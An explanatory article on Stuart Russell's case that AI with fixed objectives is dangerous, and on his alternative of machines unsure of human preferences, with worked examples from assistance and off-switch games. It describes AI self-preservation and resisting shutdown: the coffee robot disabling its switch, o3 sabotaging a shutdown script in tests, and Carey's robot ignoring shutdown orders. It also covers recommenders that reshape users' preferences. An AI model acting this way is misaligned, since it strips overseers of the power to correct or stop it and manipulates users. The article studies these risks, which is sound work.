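# Stuart Russell's lectures on the Berkeley Talks podcast

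## The podcast, the speaker and the recorded lectures

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. For more than ten years he has warned lecture audiences that people could lose control of very capable artificial intelligence (AI), and he has proposed a different way of building it. The university's podcast, Berkeley Talks, releases recordings of lectures and conversations, most of them held on campus. No episode is confirmed to contain a Russell lecture. No episode title names him between the end of May 2022 and February 2023, or between August 2025 and the autumn of 2026, and it is unknown whether any other episode features one of his lectures. He makes his argument in a book, in a series of BBC lectures and in talks given at Berkeley that other outlets recorded and released.

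### The podcast

*Berkeley Talks* is a Berkeley News podcast of full-length lectures and conversations, managed by the university's Office of Communications and Public Affairs, according to its listing. Its launch date is unconfirmed. There were 74 episodes by February 2020. Episode 142 came out on 31 May 2022 and episode 252 on 15 May 2026, an average of one every thirteen days.

The podcast includes endowed lectures, book talks, panels and keynote addresses. Episodes run from about half an hour to nearly two hours, and recent ones come with a transcript on the university's news site. An episode's release date is a poor guide to when the talk took place, because some episodes are repeats and even first releases can come out months after the event. The panel that Berkeley News released on 26 December 2025 as "How do we make better decisions? (revisiting)" dates from October 2024, and a panel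 on the history of US immigration law held in April 2025 was first released that December.

AI has been a regular subject in recent episodes. In April 2026 the psychologist Alison Gopnik explained why AI is "no match for a 4-year-old". In a lecture of 7 May 2026, the philosopher David Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. Holly Elmore's episode is the closest to Russell's concerns and the easiest to mistake for one of his. Elmore is an evolutionary biologist who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. She spoke on 9 December 2025 in the Berkeley AI Risk Speaker Series, and the 52-minute recording came out on 6 February 2026.

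### Stuart Russell

Russell wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. According to London Futurists, it first appeared in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. The Foresight Institute says more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used it. Russell earned his doctorate at Stanford and holds the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering at Berkeley. From 2008 to 2011 he was also an adjunct professor of neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco.

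Russell founded and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, though Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* calls him a co-founder. His book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, came out in 2019. According to Mindscape, it suggests that we stop building our goals into computers and have them learn the goals by watching how people behave. In 2021 he gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's yearly series by a prominent thinker. He gave the four lectures in different parts of the United Kingdom and was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). He is also a Fellow of the Royal Society and directs a second Berkeley center, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, according to the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*.

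### Looking for a Russell episode

Russell could have lectured on Berkeley Talks without being named in an episode title, because the podcast does not always put the speaker's name there. When Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist, lectured in April 2026 about his former students, the episode was titled "Leaping robots, AI companies and a NASA mission". The descriptions in UC Berkeley News' *Berkeley Talks* name the speakers in the newest episodes, numbers 253 to 261, and in those from November 2025 to early February 2026, and Russell is not among them. For others, only the titles are available. In the Berkeley News list for May 2022 to February 2023, no title is plainly about AI, and the nearest is one on designing robots after nature. In its list for August 2025 to May 2026, the episodes with AI titles are by Elmore, Gopnik and Hany Farid, who spoke about deepfakes.

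That leaves the first 141 episodes and about 70 more from between February 2023 and August 2025. A lecture that Russell gave in April 2023 falls in the later period, but only other outlets are confirmed to have released it. An older lecture would fit among the first 141 episodes. Russell was due to speak at UC Berkeley on Saturday, 15 September 2018, from 11:00 to 12:30, in a free public series. Science at Cal's notice, *Artificial Intelligence and the long-term future of humanity with Professor Stuart Russell* (2018), gives no building. The podcast had released 74 episodes by February 2020, so it would have begun in about September 2018 if they came out weekly, or in the spring of 2017 if they came out fortnightly. Either way, it could have released a recording of the lecture, but there is no evidence that it did.

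The reading list under *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Exponential View's interview with Russell, includes an item by him titled "The Long-Term Future of AI" and gives its source only as "Berkeley". The title is close to that of the 2018 lecture, and the item may be the same talk, an earlier one or a written text.

The notice includes little about what Russell said that Saturday. It begins with the "dire warnings" about AI in the news, from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk among others, followed by the questions of whether we should be concerned and, if so, what we can do about it.

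A fuller outline comes from a talk Russell gave eleven weeks later at UC Santa Cruz, as a guest in a class taught by the genome scientist David Haussler. In the abstract, Russell (2018), in *Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, said he would briefly survey recent and expected developments in AI, then discuss their consequences, some "enormously positive" and others possibly harmful, such as autonomous weapons and the replacement of people in economic roles. He would then ask whether machines could surpass people at making decisions in the real world, and whether that should worry anyone. The session lasted 65 minutes, including audience questions.

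Three years later, Russell was still using much the same abstract for his talk at UC Santa Barbara's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* (2021). It covers the same survey, the same two examples of harm, and Musk and Hawking, and ends with the two questions from the Berkeley notice in almost the same words. The Berkeley lecture very probably followed this order too. It seems to have been a standard lecture that Russell took from campus to campus. If so, the choice of recording matters little for the substance of his argument but a good deal for dating a particular phrase or example, since he may have changed either between talks.

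### Recordings from other outlets

Several recordings of Russell come from Berkeley or University of California channels other than Berkeley Talks. The one most likely to be mistaken for a Berkeley Talks episode is *How Not To Destroy The World With AI* (Russell, 2023), a lecture of 5 April 2023. UCTV, the university system's television service, released it on 16 June 2023 as a 58-minute programme in a series on the future of AI. It also appears as a podcast episode, with the same show number, in a separate feed of UC Berkeley videos, so anyone who remembers hearing Russell "on the Berkeley podcast" may well have heard this lecture.

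The other likely source of the memory is *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?*, a live onstage interview with Russell by Pat Joseph, editor-in-chief of *California*, the magazine of Berkeley's alumni association. It is episode 29 of the magazine's podcast, The Edge. The date of the event is unconfirmed, but by February 2025 a local alumni club, CAA Chicago, was sharing a link to the full video under the heading *Head of Center for Human-Compatible AI Offers Berkeley Lecture*. The word "lecture" is misleading, since the event was an interview.

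Russell is also the guest on TecHype's *Debunking AI*, a 24-minute programme dated 19 September 2023, part of a series about the hype around new technologies. It aims to clear up misunderstandings about what AI is before discussing benefits and risks.

### Objectives, optimization and kinds of AI

Russell's argument needs very little technical vocabulary, but it depends on using that little exactly.

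In AI, an objective is a rule that gives each possible outcome a score, with a higher score meaning more success. For a chess program, the rule could give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For a program that plans deliveries, it could give higher scores for fewer miles driven. A rule counts as an objective if the designers used it to decide which behaviour to keep, even if it does not resemble a wish or a feeling and is not stored inside the finished machine.

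To optimize an objective is to find, among the actions available, the one that does best by that score. Outcomes are rarely certain, so the usual method works with averages: for each action, multiply the score of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the largest total. In symbols, the machine picks the action *a* for which

Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*)

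is greatest. Here *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the machine does *a*, and U(*s*) is the score of that outcome.

Suppose a driver has to catch a train in 45 minutes and asks a navigation program for a route. The motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth, when there is a jam. The back road always takes 40. If the program's objective is to minimise the average journey time, it should choose the motorway, which averages 36 minutes (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60). If the objective is to catch the train, it should choose the back road, because the motorway would make the driver late one day in five. The map, the traffic figures and the arithmetic are correct in both cases. The route depends on the objective, and whoever wrote that objective may never have thought about trains.

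Real systems seldom find the best possible action. Chess has far too many possible games for a program to check them all, so it examines some and estimates the rest. In machine learning, most of the optimization happens before the system is used. The designers choose a score, such as the number of photographs a program labels correctly or the points it collects in a video game, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the program to raise that score. The objective therefore shapes the program's behaviour even though nobody writes that behaviour line by line. Russell calls this approach, in which people fix the objective and the machine optimizes it, the "standard model", and he thinks the field has to give it up.

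The remaining terms describe how capable a machine is. General-purpose AI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can quickly learn to act well in any kind of task, as people can. A chess program may beat every human player and still be no use for booking a flight, which a person who has never done it can learn in an afternoon. Mastering a long list of tasks is evidence of generality, but to meet the definition a machine must also be able to learn new ones quickly.

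Superintelligent AI makes better decisions than people across the whole range of real-world matters, from running a company to planning a war. It has to be general, but a machine that learned everything about as well as an ordinary person would be general and still fall well short of superintelligence. Neither kind of AI has to be conscious. In the 2021 abstract, Russell said that "one must expect" AI to eventually overtake people in "a range" of real-world decisions. This is a weaker claim than full superintelligence, and he gave no date for it.

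One decision can be "better" than another only relative to some objective, as with the motorway and the back road. A superintelligent machine would be better than people at achieving its objective, but the definition doesn't specify whether people would want the result.

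## The argument against machines with fixed objectives

Russell's case against the standard model is short enough to write out in full:

1. People build machines to achieve objectives that people give them.
2. People cannot state their objectives completely and correctly.
3. A more capable machine pursues a wrong objective more effectively.
4. So, under the standard model, greater capability makes the outcome worse.

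Russell's conclusion that better AI leads to a worse outcome runs against ordinary engineering sense, in which a better product is better for the customer. He states it just as flatly in his slides, writing "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and "Smarter AI => worse outcome" in *The Future of AI*, for a Berkeley AI course in 2021.

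### What the standard model covers

The first premise rests on the standard model's definition of intelligence, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell thinks the field copied this definition from the usual account of human intelligence, a history he titles "How we got into this mess". Neither this definition nor that of superintelligence requires that anyone want the result. Russell would rather ask whether a machine's actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, and he calls a machine beneficial if they can.

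Russell points out that AI shares the model of optimising a fixed objective with control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. An engineer designing an autopilot chooses a quantity to minimise, perhaps distance off course plus fuel burned, and looks for the controls that keep it lowest. A statistician chooses a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error, and fits the curve with the smallest total penalty. Planners in operations research minimise delivery costs, and economists look for the policy that maximises some measure of welfare. In all these fields, experts concentrate on how to optimise an objective that is supplied from outside.

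Russell objects to the habit of giving machines fixed objectives. This habit is older and more widespread than machine learning, so switching AI techniques would not fix it. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he says that learning systems, robots, game-playing programs and language systems all fit this framework. In the 2021 slides, the "agent" can even be an entire distributed system.

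With enough ingenuity, one can describe almost anything as optimizing something, so a premise this broad is not very informative in general. It is informative when somebody actually chose a score and used it to select behaviour.

### Leaving something out

Russell uses the Greek legend of King Midas to support the second premise, that people can't specify an objective correctly even when they are sure they know what they want. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and he gets exactly that. His food and drink turn to gold too, because he hadn't thought to mention any exceptions. Russell's 2020 slides make the same point with the old joke about the genie, in which the third wish is always "please undo first two wishes". The joke assumes that the wishes can be undone. A driver who dislikes the route can likewise change the settings, and a bad objective is a disaster only when people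 can't take it back.

A small example shows how leaving something out of an objective can cause harm. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between farms and the river the water comes from. If the farms get *w* units, the crops are worth √*w* to people and the living river is worth √(100 − *w*), so each extra unit to either one adds less value than the one before. But the designers score the program only on the crops.

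| Water to farms | Crops (the program's score) | River (not scored) | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 84 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The program's score rises with each row of the table and peaks when the program drains the river. The score doesn't include the river, so the program will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in crops. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the things people value compete for limited resources, and the machine's objective leaves out at least one of those things. Under fairly broad conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing such an objective eventually makes the total value to people arbitrarily low.

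The table also shows a gap in the numbered argument. Between the first row and the second, the program is optimizing the wrong objective, and this makes people better off. So premise 3 isn't enough to establish the conclusion. The machine must also be powerful enough to go past the point where the losses outweigh the gains, and what the designers left out of the objective must conflict with what they included. "Smarter AI => worse outcome" is best read as a claim about very capable machines with a wide reach. This may be why the standard model has worked so well for so long. Winning is a complete objective for chess, and most older systems were too weak or too confined to produce the outcomes at the bottom of the table.

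### Turing's warning and the coffee robot

Both sets of slides begin with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell asks how people can keep power, for ever, over entities more powerful than themselves. In an *AI Podcast* interview, he said it "doesn't take a genius" to see that making something smarter than you might be a problem.

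The quotation shows that the worry is as old as the field and came from one of its founders. The argument is thin, though, because Turing doesn't explain why a more capable machine would take control rather than keep following instructions. Russell's explanation is that the machine has a fixed objective, so the danger depends on how machines are built. The abstract of Russell's October 2025 talk at Berkeley, on UC Berkeley Tech Policy Week's event page *AI*, says Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think doom inevitable. An earlier abstract, in Bay Area Science's *Ethical AI Decision-making*, similarly says that the people who fear losing control and the people who expect great benefits are both correct, because they have different forms of AI in mind.

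Russell's coffee robot is the clearest example of the mechanism. In the 2020 slides, the robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead, so it must disable its off-switch and also "Taser all other Starbucks customers", presumably because they might get in the way.

For example, the robot might score 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, with a 10% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. Its average score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch would still give a higher average if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million, as long as the robot lost no points by doing so. AI researchers call survival an instrumental goal here because it matters only as a means to delivering the coffee and is not itself part of the objective.

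The robot needs a model of the world that includes its own off-switch, and a way to reach that switch. A chess program has neither, so people can close it without trouble. The example is about machines that can reason about their own situation, which makes them more capable in the sense that premise 3 requires.

### Feeds that change their readers

Russell's argument depends heavily on its one real-world case, since Midas is a legend and the robot is a thought experiment. A social media company scores the program that runs its feed on clickthrough, the share of displayed items that users click, and expects the program to learn what people want. According to Russell, the program can also raise its score by modifying people to be more predictable, since it can more easily find something a user will click when it can predict their tastes. In the 2020 slides he calls the result a "social media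 catastrophe".

Suppose a program has 100 chances to show a post to one user. If it matches the user's present tastes, the user clicks 30% of the time, for a total of 30 clicks. The program could instead use the first 20 chances to show outrage, which the user clicks only 10% of the time at first. If this gives the user a taste for outrage, and the click rate on the remaining 80 posts rises to 50%, the total is 2 + 40 = 42. A program scored on total clicks should choose the second plan. A program that ranks each post by the chance of an immediate click never would, because outrage posts start with a lower click rate. It might still change the user by accident, but its score doesn't reward it for doing so.

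Russell has tested this mechanism in simulation. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and a colleague trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could change. Recommenders that optimized long-term engagement had an incentive to push preferences toward whatever was easier to satisfy. The team could curb this by penalizing shifts beyond those the users would have undergone anyway, and the recommenders still got engagement. The experiment shows that an optimizer can learn to shift preferences, at least those of simulated users.

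Evidence from real feeds is mixed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues, reports the largest experiment. For three months around the 2020 US election, they replaced the ranking algorithm with a newest-first feed for a random part of their sample of more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users. Users with newest-first feeds spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change.

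In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Carroll, Yike Wang and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 people in February 2023 with those a newest-first feed would have shown them. They report that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52% in the newest-first feed, and that 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, against 38% in the newest-first feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets to those in the newest-first feed.

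In a third experiment, Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski, Chenyan Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Seeing more partisan hostility made people feel colder toward the opposing party, and seeing less made them feel warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale in each case.

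There is good evidence for the Midas half of Russell's claim, since a feed tuned for engagement shows users things they say they don't want. A change in ranking also seems able to shift people's feelings a little within days. But none of the three field experiments measured whether users become more predictable, which is the distinctive part of his claim. The null result on Facebook is evidence against large, rapid effects, but it doesn't rule out slow ones, because the experiment lasted only three months, the participants had already spent years with the algorithm, and their friends still had it. The evidence as a whole falls well short of showing a "catastrophe".

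### Objections and replies

Russell answers his critics in *Human Compatible* and in a 2019 magazine article adapted from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He treats some of the objections as jokes, but others need more of an answer. The 2021 slides include the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Another objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than a human" is meaningless. Russell replies that, by that reasoning, "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless too, and chimpanzees have nothing to fear from humans.

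**Superintelligence is too far off.** In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed leading AI researchers and found that most expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, and asked whether people should ignore a catastrophic risk just because it is more than 25 years away.

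AI progress has weakened this objection more than any other, though Russell's reply to it never depended on a date. In 2021 he listed "real understanding of language" and "long-range thinking at multiple levels of abstraction" among the things general-purpose AI still lacked, and said its arrival date was unpredictable. By the end of 2026, AI agents were finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. People still disagree widely about when superintelligence will come, but it is no longer safe to assume that it is at least 25 years away.

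One objection is that people can switch the machine off. Turing also considered this, and in a 1951 radio talk he imagined keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell answers with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. He argues that a machine better than people at achieving its objective will have planned for the switch before anyone tries to use it.

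In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script even though its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This is some experimental evidence that the coffee robot isn't pure fantasy. It doesn't prove that o3 reasoned as the robot does, since the model had also been told to finish the problems and may have confused which instruction took priority. People can still switch off today's systems, as the experimenters could here, so the objection holds for them. But it gives no reason to expect that people could switch off much more capable ones.

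Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a drive for power. They argued that humans seek dominance because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies, and that a machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being clever at reaching goals doesn't determine which goals one has. Pinker and Russell discussed the threat from AI on a podcast in 2020, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020).

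Russell can grant nearly all of this. The coffee robot has no ambition or fear of death, and it disables its off switch only so that it can fetch the coffee. Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals even supports Russell's argument, because it means that a very capable machine could have a very bad objective. The writer Michael Shermer blamed AI fears on a "false analogy between human nature and computer nature". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied similarly that warnings against treating machines as human are among the most common points in writing on AI safety.

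LeCun made a better argument in a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in October 2019. He said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add new safeguards when it misbehaved. Suppose the coffee robot loses 0.2 points for touching its switch. With a 10% chance of shutdown, it now leaves the switch alone, because its expected score is 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it disables the switch. But at a 30% chance, disabling the switch is better again, with an expected score of 0.8 rather than 0.7. A bigger penalty would fix that, but the robot could still prevent shutdown in other ways, such as locking the door. Adding safeguards later works only if the machine can't prevent the change, and a machine with a fixed objective has the same reason to prevent it as to avoid being switched off.

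In the 2021 slides, someone labelled "FB", presumably Facebook, tells Russell that you would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system with the wrong objective. Russell asks about clickthrough, and FB says the company stopped using it as the sole objective a couple of years ago because it was the wrong one. The exchange supports premise 2, but it also supports LeCun, since the company noticed the mistake and changed the objective. Russell and LeCun's real disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct such mistakes when the machine is far more capable than a social media feed, and nothing so far has settled that.

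**Some critics argue that a truly intelligent machine would know better.** *Human Compatible* imagines a geoengineering robot that asphyxiates humanity while removing the acid from the oceans. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, struggled to see any intelligence in that. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment.

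Recent AI has strengthened part of this objection. A current language model can recognize that a request for coffee doesn't license attacking people in the queue, so a machine that takes every instruction literally now seems a dated picture of AI. But a machine that can tell what people value won't necessarily act on it. A feed's algorithm could predict which posts users will regret seeing and still show them if it is scored on clicks. Greater intelligence also wouldn't determine whose interests a machine serves. In his slides, Russell responds to the hope that machines will become benevolent as they become more intelligent by listing three possible beneficiaries: Antarctic krill, bacteria and aliens.

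## The proposed alternative: machines that are unsure what people want

Russell would design machines to benefit people rather than assume that intelligent machines will do so anyway. A machine would start out not knowing what people want and would have to learn it from them, instead of being given a more carefully written objective.

### Three principles

An interview with Russell, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, sets out the three design principles in *Human Compatible*:

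1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The list goes back at least to Russell's April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything about the future that a person cares about, including things the person never mentions.

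The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots a law telling them to protect themselves. Russell says a machine should stay in working order only because that helps people, so the first principle makes a separate law unnecessary. He also thinks people don't want to become dependent on machines, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child.

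Russell calls the second principle a statement of fact more than a principle, but it is the one that separates his proposal from the standard model. He illustrates the third with someone who presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the money. An observer assumes that the person wants cash. If the person then steps back and repeats it all in front of a camera, the observer concludes that the person is an actor. Russell thinks machines could make such inferences from books as well as from watching people, and then refine the general picture for each individual.

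The machine learns what people want without adopting those wants as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that this person wants coffee, but its own aim is still to help.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and one other researcher, expresses this idea mathematically. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's objective from their behaviour. Researchers now usually call the cooperative version an assistance game.

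The game has two players, a person and a robot. The person's preferences are a quantity θ, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. On every turn, both players see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. Both then receive the same score, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and the person's preferences. Their goal is to maximize the expected total of these scores.

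The robot's score depends on θ, so even without a rule requiring it to ask questions, it gains by asking whenever the answer could raise its score through better later actions by more than asking lowers it. The person also has a reason to teach the robot, because a robot that knows more about θ will achieve a higher score for both of them.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, for a score of 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that the person probably strongly prefers staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they score 1.00 on that turn instead of 1.02, but the robot then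 makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

A robot that assumes people always do what is best for the task at hand would miss this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, and robots learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from ones that simply did the task well.

Passive watching can also leave the robot unsure what the person wants. If someone who fills a kettle might want either tea or coffee, seeing the kettle filled a hundred times won't show which. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that when an action is best under two different goals, a robot that assumes the person is simply pursuing a goal can't become certain of the true one by seeing that action, however rational the person is.

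### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure of its objective has the same incentive as the coffee robot to disable its off switch. It uses a very small assistance game in which the robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

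Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, U is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

- **Acting at once** is worth the average of U, which is 10.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Waiting** is worth 18. There is a 60% chance that U is positive, and its average is then 30, so this part contributes 0.6 × 30 = 18. In the other 40% of cases the person switches the robot off, which contributes 0.

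The robot should wait, even though it expects the action to be good. Waiting avoids the cases in which the action would do harm, which raises the expected value by 0.4 × 20 = 8, from 10 to 18.

This result doesn't depend on the numbers. A person who decides correctly turns U into max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0:

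E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the robot is 99% sure its action is good.

The robot gains from letting a person switch it off only because the person's decision carries information about U. If lightning were as likely to strike the robot when U is high as when U is low, the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to lightning.

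### When waiting stops paying

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the value of U. A correct decision is worth 18 on average and a wrong one −8, because the person then blocks every good action and allows every bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*,

which falls below 10 once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Past that point the robot does better by bypassing the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on its own, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

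A fixed error rate is a rather pessimistic assumption, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake. The paper uses a less pessimistic model, in which the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time but an action worth −40 about 2% of the time. Over the range from −40 to +60, this person is wrong in 14% of cases, but waiting is still worth about 16.5.

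Certainty is the more serious problem for Russell. If the robot is sure that U is 10, acting is worth 10, and so is waiting for a perfect decision-maker. If there is even a 1% chance that the person will wrongly stop it, waiting is worth 9.9 and the robot should act. So the robot has less incentive to wait as it learns, unless it still has real doubts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person signals their preferences to the robot. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

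Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot uncertain about everything. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

Waiting also has to do little harm. In the example above, a robot that can ask a perfect decision-maker should stop asking once a question lowers the payoff by more than 8. A robot that has to make thousands of decisions a minute could easily reach that limit.

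### Wrong beliefs and private information

The result also assumes that the robot's probabilities are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when they aren't. In his game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. A programmer's sign error makes one robot in ten calculate 54 where the true value is −50. Both 2 and 54 are better than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, and it ignores an order to shut down. It loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average over all games by 2.5, more than the 1.9 that the other 95% can add at most.

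Carey's faulty robot is uncertain about the person's preferences, as Russell recommends. But it rules out any error in its own reward formula, so nothing the person does can alert it to the mistake. If programmers instead hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order, the average rises to 0.9, but only if the robot can't avoid situations where it would receive the order. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even when the rest of the design is faulty. He chose his numbers to make the design fail, but his objection doesn't depend on them. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and the reassuring theorem assumes they haven't made one of this kind.

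Even without programming errors, the robot may know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Russell, studies this case. In its main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files on a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

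| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user, the best policy is sometimes for the assistant to run code without asking, because the user benefits.

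The assistant can solve this problem by telling the user which type of code it has. The user can then choose correctly every time, which gives an average of 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Partial remedies are less reliable. In a variant of the game, giving the user more detail about the operating system made the assistant ask less often, and allowing a few more messages can do the same in other games.

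This is awkward for Russell's proposal, because a superintelligent machine would know a lot that it couldn't fully explain to anyone. Bypassing people is harmless in the file game because the assistant's beliefs are correct, but a machine with Carey's sign error would bypass them just as confidently.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of every goal the person might have, and the computation grows very quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational person, but experiments still used fewer than 20 possible goals.

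*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-wrote, used a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

A standard trial-and-error learning method failed almost completely. Most of the assistant's early guesses lost points, so it learned to do very little. In the team's method, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a planning procedure uses these predictions to choose an action. With a simulated person, this assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and reduced the person's actions only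 to 241.

The team then tested the assistant with 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with three helpers. Participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often responded by removing others like them.

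This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while it is still working out what someone wants. It is much weaker evidence that people could control such a machine, because the assistant had no off switch and could not gain by resisting anyone. A blueprint is also far simpler than a person's preferences, since it is complete and stays the same until the house is finished.

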